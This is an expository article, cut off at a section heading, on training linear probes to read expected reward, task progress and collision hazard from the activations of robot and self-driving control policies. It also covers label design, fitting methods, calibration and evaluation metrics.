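# Reading expected rewards and hazards from the activations of control policies

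## Policies, future reward and probes

A control policy is a function, now usually a neural network, that maps what a vehicle or robot senses to its next action. Its input may be camera images, joint angles or a written instruction, and its output may be a steering angle or a short sequence of motor commands. The output doesn't include an estimate of how the next few seconds will go, so researchers have begun to look for such estimates in the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute between input and action. Their usual tool is the probe, a small model that they train to predict one quantity from the activations, such as future reward or whether a collision or task failure will occur.

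A car can ease off behind a slow truck well before the gap gets tight without its policy forecasting anything, even though a passenger might say the car saw the trouble coming. This makes it harder than it looks to test whether anything inside the policy represents the coming danger.

### Reward, return and value

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a system by letting it act and scoring the results. At each time step, the policy receives an observation and outputs an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a number called the reward. Engineers write the rule that computes the reward. For the car, this rule might give credit for progress along the route, deduct for harsh braking and deduct heavily for a collision.

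A single reward covers a single step, and good driving often costs something now for the sake of later. Easing off behind the truck gives up progress. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an open textbook, makes the same point with a drone that must leave the users it serves in order to recharge. What counts is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones discounted:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

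Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which lies between 0 and 1. Only the immediate reward counts when $\gamma = 0$, and distant rewards count almost as much as near ones when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

Nobody can compute a return until the rewards have arrived. The forecast of it is the value, the return to expect on average from a state $s$ if a given policy $\pi$ does the driving:

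$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,\right]$$

Value depends on the policy as well as the scene, which is why the superscript is needed. For example, the same position behind a truck has a high value if the policy brakes in time and a low value if it doesn't.

A car's cameras cannot see through a truck, so a driving policy may not observe the full state of the road. For such cases, *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) defines value on the history $h_t$, which is everything the policy has observed and done so far, as $V^{\pi}(h_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t \mid h_t]$. Suppose a queue of stationary cars stands just beyond the truck. The expected return given the full state of the road is low, but the expected return given only what the cameras have recorded is higher, because it averages over everything that might be beyond the truck, and usually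 nothing is there. A forecast inside the policy can do no better than that average, since the policy has no other information.

### Actor and critic

Many training methods give the job of estimating value to a second network, or to a second output on the same network. In these actor-critic methods the actor is the policy itself. The critic outputs an estimate $\hat V$ of the return to come, and training adjusts it to shrink the squared gap between its estimates and targets computed from the rewards that actually followed. Bista calls it "a learned measuring instrument", which is apt, because its purpose is to grade the actor's choices. After each action the training program computes

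$$\hat A_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t),$$

the amount by which things turned out better than the critic's estimate. If the figure is positive, the update makes that action more probable in that situation; if it is negative, less. The car eases off, the gap to the truck stops shrinking and the estimate of future reward rises by more than the lost progress costs, so easing off behind trucks becomes more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that Schwarke, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *RSL-RL*, describe as a standard in robot learning, trains actors in broadly this way.

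Only the actor is needed to choose actions, so engineers commonly deploy it without the critic once training ends. Often the critic could not be deployed anyway, because it relies on information that exists only in a simulator. In *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017), an early example, the critic learned from the full state of the simulated world while the actor learned from rendered images, and the resulting behaviour transferred to real robots. The practice has since spread. In *Learning to Recover* (2025), on wheel-legged robots that get up after a fall, the critic's inputs include collision states that no sensor supplies outside simulation. In *Look Forward to Walk Backward* (2026), on legged locomotion, the critic receives the true values of quantities that the actor receives only as estimates. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault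 Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) gives its critic the true degradation of each thruster, which the actor never receives, and runs only the actor at test time.

This is sound engineering. Ebi and colleagues prove that such extra information leaves the policy's expected update unchanged, provided it depends only on the true state of the world. It can also make the critic's training targets less noisy. But the critic is unhelpful for getting a running estimate of future reward, because it cannot run on the road, and even in the simulator its estimate is not the actor's. If the critic's inputs include the queue beyond the truck, it can output a low value while nothing in the actor's inputs indicates a hazard.

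Some systems keep the critic during deployment. *ValueFormer* (2026) describes a critic whose output an operator can follow frame by frame, as an alert that a robot's task is going wrong. *PAVE* (2026) is closer to the usual pattern. Its critic labels experience offline for the robot's policy to learn from, and does no safety filtering while the robot moves. *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (2025) notes that roboticists sometimes call any runtime monitor a "critic" by analogy, including a vision-language model that checks images for success or failure. Such a monitor is a critic in the reinforcement-learning sense only if it was trained to estimate future reward.

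Once the critic is removed, any remaining forecast must be in the actor's layers. The actor and critic often share early layers, in which case the critic's training has shaped part of the deployed network. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) found in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* that when the two are separate, the actor's layers tend to specialise in information relevant to actions, and the critic's in information about value and dynamics. So researchers need to test whether a stand-alone actor contains a forecast.

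### Policies trained on reward and policies trained by imitation

A large share of recent robot policies never had a critic to lose. They learned from demonstrations. The prominent family is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Its builders start from a model pretrained on images and text and then fine-tune it on recordings of people or scripts doing the task. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) gives the objective of this supervised fine-tuning, which in simplified form is

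$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\,\ell(\hat a_t, a_t)\,\right],$$

where $a_t$ is the demonstrator's action (in practice a short sequence of actions), $\hat a_t$ is the policy's, $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\ell$ measures the mismatch between the two.

That formula contains no reward or collision penalty. Human drivers slow down behind trucks, so a policy that slows down in the same scenes has a low loss. The loss is the same whether the policy's layers compute something like a collision risk or merely associate the back of a truck with pressing the accelerator less.

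How a policy was trained affects what a probe can find. If the policy learned from reward, its training reward function defines "expected reward", and training pushed its behaviour towards more of it. This is a reason to look for a representation of expected reward in the policy, but it does not prove that one exists. An imitation-trained policy still has a value in the formal sense, which a researcher can estimate by letting it drive, scoring the results with any reward function, and averaging the scores. But the researcher chooses that reward function, and nothing in the policy's training favoured high reward as such. A probe that predicts this value well has found information that was useful for copying the demonstrator or that earlier training left in the network.

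Many policies are trained with both imitation and reward. *Beyond Imitation* covers reinforcement learning as a further way to fine-tune the same pretrained VLAs. *ValueFormer* describes RECAP, a method behind the robot policy π*0.6. RECAP trains a critic on robot experience, reduces the critic's judgements to a yes-or-no indicator, and gives that indicator to the policy as an input. Imitation can also follow reinforcement learning. Engineers may train one policy on reward using inputs available only in simulation, then train a second policy to copy its behaviour without those inputs. Schwarke and colleagues provide a tool for this, in which the student policy acts, the expert's actions relabel the student's data, and the student trains on the result. The policy that runs on the robot is then trained by imitation, although the behaviour it imitates was learned from reward. Calling it simply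 "a reinforcement-learning policy" leaves out the imitation step that produced its weights.

### Activations and the linear probe

When a policy processes an image, each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called the layer's activations. In a transformer, the architecture common in VLAs, each layer $i$ adds its result to the vector it receives, $z^{i+1} = z^i + f^i(z^i)$. One can record $z^i$ at each depth and test what information it holds.

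A linear probe is about the simplest way to ask. It consists of one weight for each entry of the vector, plus an offset:

$$\text{score} = w^{\top} z + b$$

*Progress Probes P^2* (2026) describes how to obtain the probe's weights for VLAs. One feeds recorded observations through the policy, stores the activations at each time step, pairs them with the quantity of interest at that step, and fits $w$ and $b$ to the pairs. The policy's own weights do not change.

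In the truck example, suppose one number in a layer rises as the gap ahead closes and another rises with the car's own speed. Real layers are rarely this tidy, and a probe's weights usually spread over many entries. Suppose also that someone has labeled each moment of the recorded drives by whether a collision or an emergency stop followed soon after. A probe fitted to those labels will put positive weight on both numbers, so its score will rise as the car approaches the truck and fall once the car eases off. The score goes to whoever is watching and is not fed back to the brakes.

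Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) give a real example with the same structure in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*. They fine-tuned π0.5, a VLA, on demonstrations of tabletop tasks, so their policy is imitation-trained. The probe's target is the fraction of the task's time remaining, which they regard as a natural proxy for value when there is a goal to reach. A linear probe predicted it with an R² of 0.95.

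### Three questions to keep apart

**Can a probe decode a forecast from the activations?** This is the easiest of the three questions to answer, but the answer is easy to overinterpret. A probe on the car's policy may score well because the layer encodes how large the truck appears in the image, which correlates with danger in the recorded drives but isn't a forecast. Bhardwaj and colleagues found a similar problem. When they kept the images the same but changed the instruction, for example from moving a pear to moving an apple, the output of their accurate probe barely changed, even though the robot had made no progress on the new task. They therefore distinguish "weak" decodability, where a probe works on data like its training data, from "strong" decodability, where it also responds correctly when someone changes the inputs that the answer depends on.

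Testing whether a policy uses a forecast requires editing the network's activations. If raising the collision score inside the network makes the car brake on an empty road, and lowering it makes the car keep driving towards the truck, the policy uses that information. If neither edit has any effect, the forecast may be a by-product. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), which studies reward-trained policies, treats this test as separate from decoding. After a linear classifier has recovered a task's hidden state from the policy's features, the experimenters edit the activations along the decoded direction, check whether the action changes as the task's rules predict, and compare the result with a random edit of equal size. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) shows why that comparison is needed. In a network that solves puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes, probes could decode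 many task variables, yet deleting a probe's direction from the activations disturbed performance about as little as deleting a random one.

Using a forecast to explain a policy's action requires different evidence from using it to support a safety claim. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts explanations by whether they target a whole policy, a particular sequence of behaviour or a single action. "It braked because it predicted a collision" explains a single action. That explanation is true only if the policy uses the forecast and the forecast made the difference on that occasion. A safety claim requires neither condition, only a score that rises early enough, misses few real dangers and raises few false alarms. A probe could in principle provide such a score using information that the policy ignores.

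In the π0.5 experiments, Bhardwaj and colleagues pushed the activations along their probe's direction, but the robot's actions did not shift towards those of a later stage in the task. The same kind of probe still detected stalled tasks, with results competitive with detectors trained on labelled failures. Similarly, a collision risk decoded from a car's driving policy could provide a useful warning even if the car's braking did not depend on it, but a passenger would then be wrong to cite that risk as the reason the car slowed.

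## How a forecasting probe is built and scored

A linear probe is a simple formula with perhaps a few thousand weights, and fitting it is the easy part. What it can forecast depends on which drives are in its training data and how the researcher labels each moment of them. The choice of score strongly affects how good the forecast looks, especially when the event is rare.

### Recording rollouts and choosing a layer

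Building a forecasting probe starts with rollouts, which are complete runs of the policy through a task or route. At every step the researcher saves the activations, the action, each component of the reward and any collision or other bad event. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, did this with three imitation-trained driving policies on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, a benchmark in the CARLA driving simulator. They paired each policy's activations with the failures in its own runs.

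Passing existing recordings through the network takes less work than collecting new rollouts. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) fitted their simulation probe to 300 successful demonstrations passed through the imitation-trained π0.5, so they needed no failures for training. However, the labels then describe the demonstrator's future rather than the policy's, so a probe fitted this way needs a test on the policy's own rollouts. They tested theirs on 600 of them.

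A policy's own rollouts are also incomplete, because they cover only the situations the policy gets into. For example, a car that always leaves a long gap to the car ahead yields almost no data on short gaps. High probe accuracy on these rollouts can mean that the features track the situation well, or only that the policy stays in a few situations that are easy to tell apart. *When Does Reward Teach State?* includes an extra probe on random play for this reason.

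Researchers don't know beforehand which layer holds the most useful information, so they usually fit a probe at several depths and compare the probes on validation data. Comparing them on the test data would inflate the result, because the best of several noisy scores is high partly by luck. The best layer can differ between familiar and new tasks. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, probed several imitation-trained robot policies for eventual success. In the policy OpenVLA, layer 7 of the language model gave the best forecast on familiar tasks, but the vision backbone gave the best one on new tasks. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, found that in an imitation-trained driving policy an early layer held more information than a late one about where surrounding vehicles would go.

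A transformer layer produces a vector for each token, such as a patch of the image or a word of the instruction, but a plain linear probe needs one vector per step. Bhardwaj and colleagues average the token vectors. Driving networks with separate vectors for cars and lanes need more careful pooling.

### Four targets and a stopped truck

Suppose a car is approaching a stopped truck, and the discount factor is γ = 0.9. If the car holds its speed, it earns a reward of 1 for progress on each of three steps, then hits the truck and receives −10. If it brakes, it earns 0.5 for progress on each of four steps. Either way, the rollout ends there.

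The most direct label for a step is its observed return $G_t$, summed to the last step $T$ of the rollout. Holding speed gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 − 7.29 = −4.58, and braking gives 1.72. Many robot tasks reward only success at the end. Zhang and colleagues therefore label each step of a successful rollout with γ raised to the number of steps remaining, using γ = 0.99, so the label rises towards 1 as success approaches. They label every step of a failed rollout 0.

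A return of −4.58 could come from one crash or from a long run of mildly bad steps. Splitting the reward into its components removes that ambiguity:

$$G_t^{(c)} = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t} \gamma^k r^{(c)}_{t+k}, \qquad \sum_c G_t^{(c)} = G_t$$

Here $r^{(c)}$ is the part of the reward that belongs to component $c$. Holding speed has a progress return of 2.71 and a collision return of −7.29.

The component returns still don't show when the collision comes. For that, one can keep the next $N$ rewards apart and lump together only what follows them:

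$$\left(r_t,\ \gamma r_{t+1},\ \dots,\ \gamma^{N-1} r_{t+N-1},\ \sum_{k \ge N} \gamma^k r_{t+k}\right)$$

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) introduced this target in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*. They built it into the reward estimators of Atari-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning, but a probe can use the same target. They prove that the expected parts sum to the ordinary value, and note that the sum does not determine the parts. A network they trained only on the sum did not learn the parts, so each part needs its own error term. For long horizons they group several steps into one part, which shortens the output but makes the timing less precise.

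The last target drops reward altogether. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the set of steps at which a bad event occurs. The hazard label over a window of $W$ steps is

$$y_t^{(W)} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if some } t^* \in \mathcal{T} \text{ has } 0 \le t^* - t \le W \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Liang and colleagues treat collisions, red-light violations, stop-sign violations and route departures as events, and set $W$ to 40 simulator steps, or two seconds. The truck's labels at the first step are as follows:

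| Target at the first step | Holding speed | Braking |
|---|---|---|
| Return | −4.58 | 1.72 |
| Progress return | 2.71 | 1.72 |
| Collision return | −7.29 | 0 |
| Next two rewards, then the rest | 1, 0.9, −6.48 | 0.5, 0.45, 0.77 |
| Hazard label, W = 3 steps | 1 | 0 |

With $W = 2$, the first step of the crash would have the label 0, although the car is already heading for the truck. A researcher has to choose the window based on how early a warning would be useful, and each choice defines a different forecasting problem.

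If a recording stops for an unrelated reason before the window ends, the label is unknown, and writing 0 would be a guess. Steps after a first collision can also make a probe's score misleading. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026), a study of simulated agents that follow written directions, found that movement history predicts repeated contact very well, but predicting a first contact requires information about the geometry ahead. A probe that is bad at anticipating first collisions will therefore still score well on a test set full of repeat collisions.

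### Splitting and fitting

The split into training and test data has to keep whole episodes together. At 20 steps a second, neighbouring steps are 50 milliseconds apart and have nearly identical activations. A random split by step would put near-copies on both sides, and the probe could score well by recognising the drive. Liang and colleagues assigned 132 routes to training, 44 to validation and 44 to testing, with no route in two groups. *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation* (2026), which probes a video model rather than a control policy, also keeps all clips from one source video in the same cross-validation fold.

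Holding out whole tasks is a harder test than holding out rollouts of familiar tasks. Zhang and colleagues' π0.5 probe had an R² (a measure of fit with a maximum of 1) of 0.74 on held-out rollouts of familiar tasks and 0.55 on tasks absent from its training data. Both figures are legitimate, but only the lower one helps predict how the probe would do on a new task.

For a numerical target such as the return, the usual choice is a ridge probe. The researcher first rescales every entry of the activation vector to zero mean and unit spread, with statistics from the training episodes only, and then finds the weights that minimise

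$$\sum_t \left(G_t - w^{\top}\tilde z_t - b\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

where $\tilde z_t$ is the rescaled activation vector. The last term penalises large weights. Without it, a probe with thousands of inputs and a few hundred episodes can fit accidents of the training drives. Zhang and colleagues choose the strength $\lambda$ by cross-validation over a fixed grid of values.

A yes-or-no hazard label calls for a logistic probe, which squashes the linear score into the range from 0 to 1:

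$$\hat p_t = \sigma(w^{\top}\tilde z_t + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The probe's training loss is the cross-entropy, $-y_t \log \hat p_t - (1-y_t)\log(1-\hat p_t)$, averaged over steps. Hazards are rare, so the loss on positive steps usually gets a larger weight, as in the probes of Liang and colleagues. Otherwise the thousands of uneventful steps would dominate the fit.

### Observed returns or temporal-difference consistency

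So far each label has come from what happened later in the rollout, which is called Monte Carlo fitting. Another method, borrowed from the training of critics, trains the probe only to make successive forecasts consistent with each other and with the reward in between. The loss at each step is the square of the temporal-difference (TD) error, $r_t + \gamma \hat V(z_{t+1}) - \hat V(z_t)$, where $\hat V$ is the probe's output. The same quantity is used to grade the actor's choices in actor-critic training. The update treats the forecast for the next step as a fixed number.

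Suppose the policy usually brakes for the truck but fails to one time in ten. The expected return at the first step is then 0.9 × 1.72 − 0.1 × 4.58, or about 1.09. Each Monte Carlo label is either 1.72 or −4.58, so with only a few rollouts the fit depends heavily on whether any of them includes a crash. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a textbook, gives this noise as one reason for using the TD target. Another is that a full return is available only once the episode ends. The TD target combines one observed reward with the probe's forecast at the next step, which already averages over other drives through similar scenes. However, any error in that forecast passes into the label.

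*On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (2023) proves that, in the limit of large data, TD value estimates are never less accurate than Monte Carlo ones if the estimator can store a separate value for every state. A linear probe on frozen activations cannot do this, so the theorem doesn't show whether TD is more accurate for probes.

Results on robots also tend to favor TD. In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) trained predictors of task success for several imitation-trained VLAs. They show that the predictor with the lowest possible mean squared error against the final outcome is the policy's value function, when the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This justifies using TD to train the predictor. In every setting they tried, TD-trained predictors had lower error than predictors trained on the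 outcomes with cross-entropy. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) shows a failed attempt in which the robot never grasped the object. The Monte Carlo predictor still gave the attempt fairly high scores, while the TD predictor's scores stayed low throughout.

TD can be badly wrong in states outside the training data. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts whether a humanoid robot can still recover its balance. When trained by TD alone, the monitor was too optimistic in unfamiliar states, and adding Monte Carlo targets made it more stable. Zhang and colleagues avoid TD for another reason. They want the result to reflect what is in the representation, and a TD fit can fail even when the information is there, because it trains on its own changing forecasts. That seems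 the right choice for studying what a policy contains. For a running monitor, which needs a smooth and accurate score, there is a better case for TD or a mixture of TD and Monte Carlo.

### The avoided-hazard problem

With either fitting method, the probe forecasts what happens under the policy that produced the rollouts, which is a problem when that policy is good. Suppose the policy brakes for every stopped truck. Its rollouts contain many returns of 1.72 but none of −4.58, and the hazard label is 0 on every step, including the approach to a truck. A probe fitted to these outcomes will therefore output a low hazard even when the policy is braking to avoid a truck.

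The labels are correct. They record the chance of a collision given that this policy carries on driving,

$$H^{\pi}(s) = P(\text{event within } W \mid s,\ \pi),$$

and for a policy that always brakes this is close to zero. Someone who calls the truck a hazard has another quantity in mind, the chance of a collision if the car did something else first:

$$H^{\pi}(s, a) = P(\text{event within } W \mid s,\ \text{do } a,\ \text{then follow } \pi)$$

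If $a$ is "hold speed for three steps", that chance is near 1. If the network contains a signal that represents "truck ahead" and triggers the brakes, the signal is strongest on steps labeled 0, so fitting the probe to these labels doesn't favor giving it a positive weight.

A probe for the return does slightly better. Its forecast near the truck is below 3.44, the discounted return from driving at full speed on an empty road and earning 1 on each of the four steps. But the entire drop comes from the progress component, and a red light would cause the same drop.

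A policy that occasionally fails supplies some positive labels, but these come from times when it did not brake. The probe then learns whatever accompanies a missed response, perhaps glare or a truck in an odd position. This suits Liang and colleagues, who aim to anticipate the policy's failures, but a researcher can learn much less from such a probe about how the policy represents dangers it handles well.

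The most direct remedy is to simulate the alternatives. Researchers can restore the simulator to the moment before the car braked and make the car hold its speed instead. The label is then the fraction of these trials that end in a collision. Zhang and colleagues use the same procedure for robot arms, though to choose actions rather than to label hazards. At each decision, they draw 16 candidate action sequences from the policy, try the first five actions of each from the same saved state, and restore the simulator afterwards.

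When outcomes are random, each state needs more than one trial. The experiments in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* worked about equally well with ten or more simulated rollouts per label and got worse with one. Choosing which alternative actions to try is harder than choosing the number of rollouts. Trying full throttle towards a truck would make nearly every street look deadly, while the policy's own candidate actions may all be to brake, which would hide the danger.

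Recorded drives on real roads cannot be restarted, so hazards in them have to be measured by near misses, using measures such as the smallest gap or the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed). *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) gives an example that a collision test does not flag. A path planned by VAD, an imitation-trained driving policy, never overlaps another road user within four seconds, but the distance to one of them falls from 57.8 metres to 3.4. At the closing speed of about 4 metres a second, that gap would close in less than a second. The study's learned risk score for the path is also high, at 0.975.

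Such measures detect hazards better when the car brakes late than when it brakes early, because early braking keeps the gap from getting small. Time to collision works better here than the gap because it is already short just before the car brakes. It extrapolates from the current speeds, like a very crude simulation in which nobody reacts.

The remaining remedy for a shortage of collisions is to collect data with a worse policy. Jeon and colleagues trained a driving policy by reinforcement learning (PPO) on increasing numbers of scenes, and its rate of collisions with other vehicles fell from 9.1% with 100 scenes to 2.3% with 10,000. This left them with too little data when they analysed the moments before collisions. They excluded any part of the map around the car with fewer than 100 collision cases, which ruled out much of the map for the PPO policy. An earlier checkpoint would have supplied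 more cases. Dumas, Laurito and colleagues, who probed PPO agents that play the video game Pong, suggest adding noise to the policy and including those rollouts in the data.

The activations must still come from the policy under study, so the researcher has to feed it the weaker driver's observations. The labels then measure the hazard when the weaker driver is driving, which is a reasonable proxy for danger if the reported result names that driver. Replaying these observations also exposes the good policy to scenes it would never have reached, where its activations may be unlike any in normal use.

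### Turning scores into probabilities

A logistic probe outputs a number between 0 and 1, but that number isn't necessarily an accurate probability. Giving rare positives extra weight in the loss is enough to push it above the true risk. If positives count $k$ times as much as negatives, the output for a step with true risk $p$ tends towards $kp/(kp + 1 - p)$. With $k = 99$, a step with a 1% risk gets an output of 0.5.

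Calibration repairs this. A probe is well calibrated if, among all the steps where it outputs 5%, the event follows 5% of the time. The common check sorts the forecasts into bins and averages the mismatch:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\lvert \bar p_k - \bar y_k \rvert$$

In this expected calibration error, bin $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ forecasts, with mean forecast $\bar p_k$ and observed event rate $\bar y_k$. A standard correction for miscalibration, which Francis-Meretzki and colleagues call temperature scaling, replaces the probe's linear score $x$ with $ax + b$ before the squashing step and fits $a$ and $b$ on separate episodes. If $a$ is positive, the ranking of the steps doesn't change.

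Good calibration alone is of little use, since a probe that outputs the average event rate on every step is perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, the mean of $(\hat p_t - y_t)^2$, also penalises forecasts that fail to separate dangerous steps from safe ones. The score needs a reference point when events are rare. At an event rate of 1%, the constant forecast already scores 0.0099, close to the perfect score of 0. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues plot the constant forecast's score for comparison.

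### Testing the forecast

For numerical targets the usual score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (G_t - \hat G_t)^2}{\sum_t (G_t - \bar G)^2},$$

the share of the variation in the target that the probe accounts for. Predicting the average $\bar G$ every time scores 0, and a worse probe goes negative. When collisions are very rare, most of the variation in the return may come from progress, and then a probe can have a high R² and miss every collision. Scoring each reward component separately brings this to light. A high R² also needs a baseline beside it. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, random projections, which owe nothing to training, reached 0.56 on familiar tasks.

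Accuracy is a misleading score for hazard labels when dangerous steps are rare. If 1% of steps are dangerous, a probe that never flags anything is 99% accurate. ROC-AUC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how common dangerous steps are. It is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

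Anyone who has to act on the warnings does care how common danger is. Take 10,000 steps, of which 100 are dangerous, and a probe that detects 90% of the dangerous steps and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. It raises 90 true flags and 495 false ones, so only 90 of 585, about 15%, are true. In general, with prevalence $q$, detection rate $d$ and false-positive rate $f$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{q\,d}{q\,d + (1-q)\,f}.$$

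This probe would need a false-positive rate of about 0.9%, rather than 5%, for half of its flags to be correct. On a test set with equal numbers of dangerous and safe steps, the same probe would have a precision of 95%. Balanced test sets are common, and Bhardwaj and colleagues use one with equal numbers of successful and failed rollouts. Their ROC-AUC also applies to a robot that rarely fails, as long as the failures are of a similar kind, but a precision measured on their test set would not.

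A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall (the detection rate) as the alarm threshold moves. The area under it, PR-AUC, is roughly equal to the prevalence for a probe that guesses, so a score of 0.26 may be good or bad depending on the prevalence. Liang and colleagues tested one fixed probe on the policy DriveTransformer and widened the evaluation window from one second to three. PR-AUC rose from 0.176 to 0.315, while ROC-AUC fell from 0.856 to 0.803. The longer window marked more steps as positive, which raises PR-AUC by itself, and the added steps were further from the event and harder to rank. PR-AUC values are therefore comparable only between tests with the same events and the same window.

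These scores treat each step separately, so Liang and colleagues also report two scores for whole events. Event recall is the share of events with at least one alert in the window before them. The penalised lead time is the average time from the earliest alert in the window to the event, counting events without an alert as 0. On DriveTransformer, with a two-second window and a threshold that flags at most 5% of safe steps, event recall was 0.497 and the penalised lead time was 0.70 seconds. Averaged over only the events that had an alert, the lead time was about 1.4 seconds.

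An alarm that flickers can score well on both event recall and lead time. For example, an alarm that flags 5% of all steps at random has a probability of $1 - 0.95^{40}$, or 87%, of firing at least once in the 40 steps before an event, and its penalised lead is about 1.2 seconds. Both numbers beat the probe's, although the alarm contains no information. Real scores change slowly from step to step and so flicker less, but the problem also occurs in practice. On the policy UniAD, one of the comparison methods alerted on 49% of events even though its ROC-AUC was 0.520, barely above guessing. Lead times are therefore informative only alongside a ROC-AUC or PR-AUC, and a test that requires the alert to persist for several steps would be more convincing.

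It also matters whether detection time is measured from the start of the task or back from the failure. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that their probe separates failed from successful simulated rollouts with a ROC-AUC of 0.909, using the highest score in each rollout. At a 5% false alarm rate, it had caught none of the failures a quarter of the way through the episode, 19% by halfway and 64% by the end. On average, detection came 60% of the way through the episode. Because this average is measured from the start of the task, it includes alarms that went off after the robot had already failed.

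## What training leads a policy to represent about its future

A probe can find only what a network has learned to represent, and training an actor doesn't necessarily teach it to represent a forecast. To choose an action, the actor has to rank the available actions correctly, which it can do without estimating how well the drive will go.

### Why an actor can do without value

Write $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ for the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. The value $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the same whichever action comes next, so subtracting it doesn't change which action is best:

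$$\arg\max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \arg\max_a \left[\,Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)\,\right]$$

The difference in brackets is called the advantage of the action. For the car approaching the stopped truck, braking was worth 1.72 and holding speed −4.58, so braking was better by 6.30. In a second scene where both returns were 50 higher, braking would still be better by 6.30. An actor that has learned only the size of this gap, or only that braking is better, acts equally well in both scenes. A probe could not recover the difference of 50 between the scenes from that information.

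Garcin and colleagues call a representation optimal if it allows the lowest possible training loss with the fewest distinct internal states. In their example, an agent accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. It earns more for a correct decision than for a mistake, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective part. The optimal actor needs just two internal states, for "accept" and "reject". The critic needs a separate state for every possible value, and the value depends on how many parts remain. With a reward of 1 per correct decision and no discounting, the value with five parts remaining is 5 for an agent that makes no mistakes, whether the current part is sound or defective.

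Each network can therefore discard information the other needs. An actor that received only the critic's representation would have no information about the current part, and it would do best to reject every part to keep the episode from ending early.

Keeping value information can even do harm. Suppose an agent trains on a limited set $L$ of game levels. Garcin and colleagues bound the amount by which its average return on those levels can exceed its average return over all levels:

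$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\; I(Z_A; L)}$$

Here $|L|$ is the number of training levels, $D$ limits how large returns can be, and $I(Z_A;L)$ is the mutual information between the actor's features and the level's identity, which measures how much the features reveal about which level the agent is in. Value partly identifies the level. On the assembly line, for example, only levels with many parts ever reach high values. An actor that stores such information may learn rules that work only on the training levels. Because the bound is only an upper limit, poor generalisation is possible but not certain when $I(Z_A;L)$ is large.

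This argument describes only the smallest sufficient representation. Real networks have spare capacity and keep much information they don't need, so we have to measure whether an actor holds value information.

### What changes when the two networks separate

Garcin and colleagues trained PPO agents on Procgen, a benchmark of 16 video games with generated levels. In one version, the actor and critic shared their early layers. In the other, they were separate networks. The researchers estimated how much information the features held about four things. "Value" here means the discounted return that actually followed. The table gives the change from the shared layers to each separate network.

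| Information in the features about | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level this is | −20% | +35% |
| Value | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two successive steps | +23% | −48% |
| The features at the next step | −96% | +324% |

Most of this fits the theory, except that the actor's value information rose by 37% even though the actor was not trained to predict value and the critic no longer shaped its layers.

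After separation, the critic can influence the actor only through the estimates used to grade the actor's choices. These estimates might teach the actor to extract more value information from its observations, or lead it to situations where the observations contain more of that information. Garcin and colleagues computed the share of the available value information that reaches the actor's features, $I(Z_A;V)/I(O;V)$, where $O$ stands for the observations. That share did not change significantly, while the value information in the observations increased. The actor had therefore become no better at extracting value information, and it probably visited situations where the observations contained more of it.

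A driving policy that learned to stay further back from trucks would see past them better, and a value probe on its activations could then score higher even if the network processed each image exactly as before. So when a probe scores higher on one policy than on another, that is weak evidence that training taught the higher-scoring policy to forecast.

Some training methods deliberately teach the actor to represent value. Phasic policy gradient (PPG), a relative of PPO, periodically trains the actor's layers to predict value through an extra output. Earlier studies disagreed about whether this helps. Garcin and colleagues trace much of the benefit to the large and varied batches of experience PPG uses for this step, which favour value information that holds across levels. Anyone who probes a deployed actor for value should first check whether its training included such a step or layers shared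 with the critic, since either would make a positive result unsurprising.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

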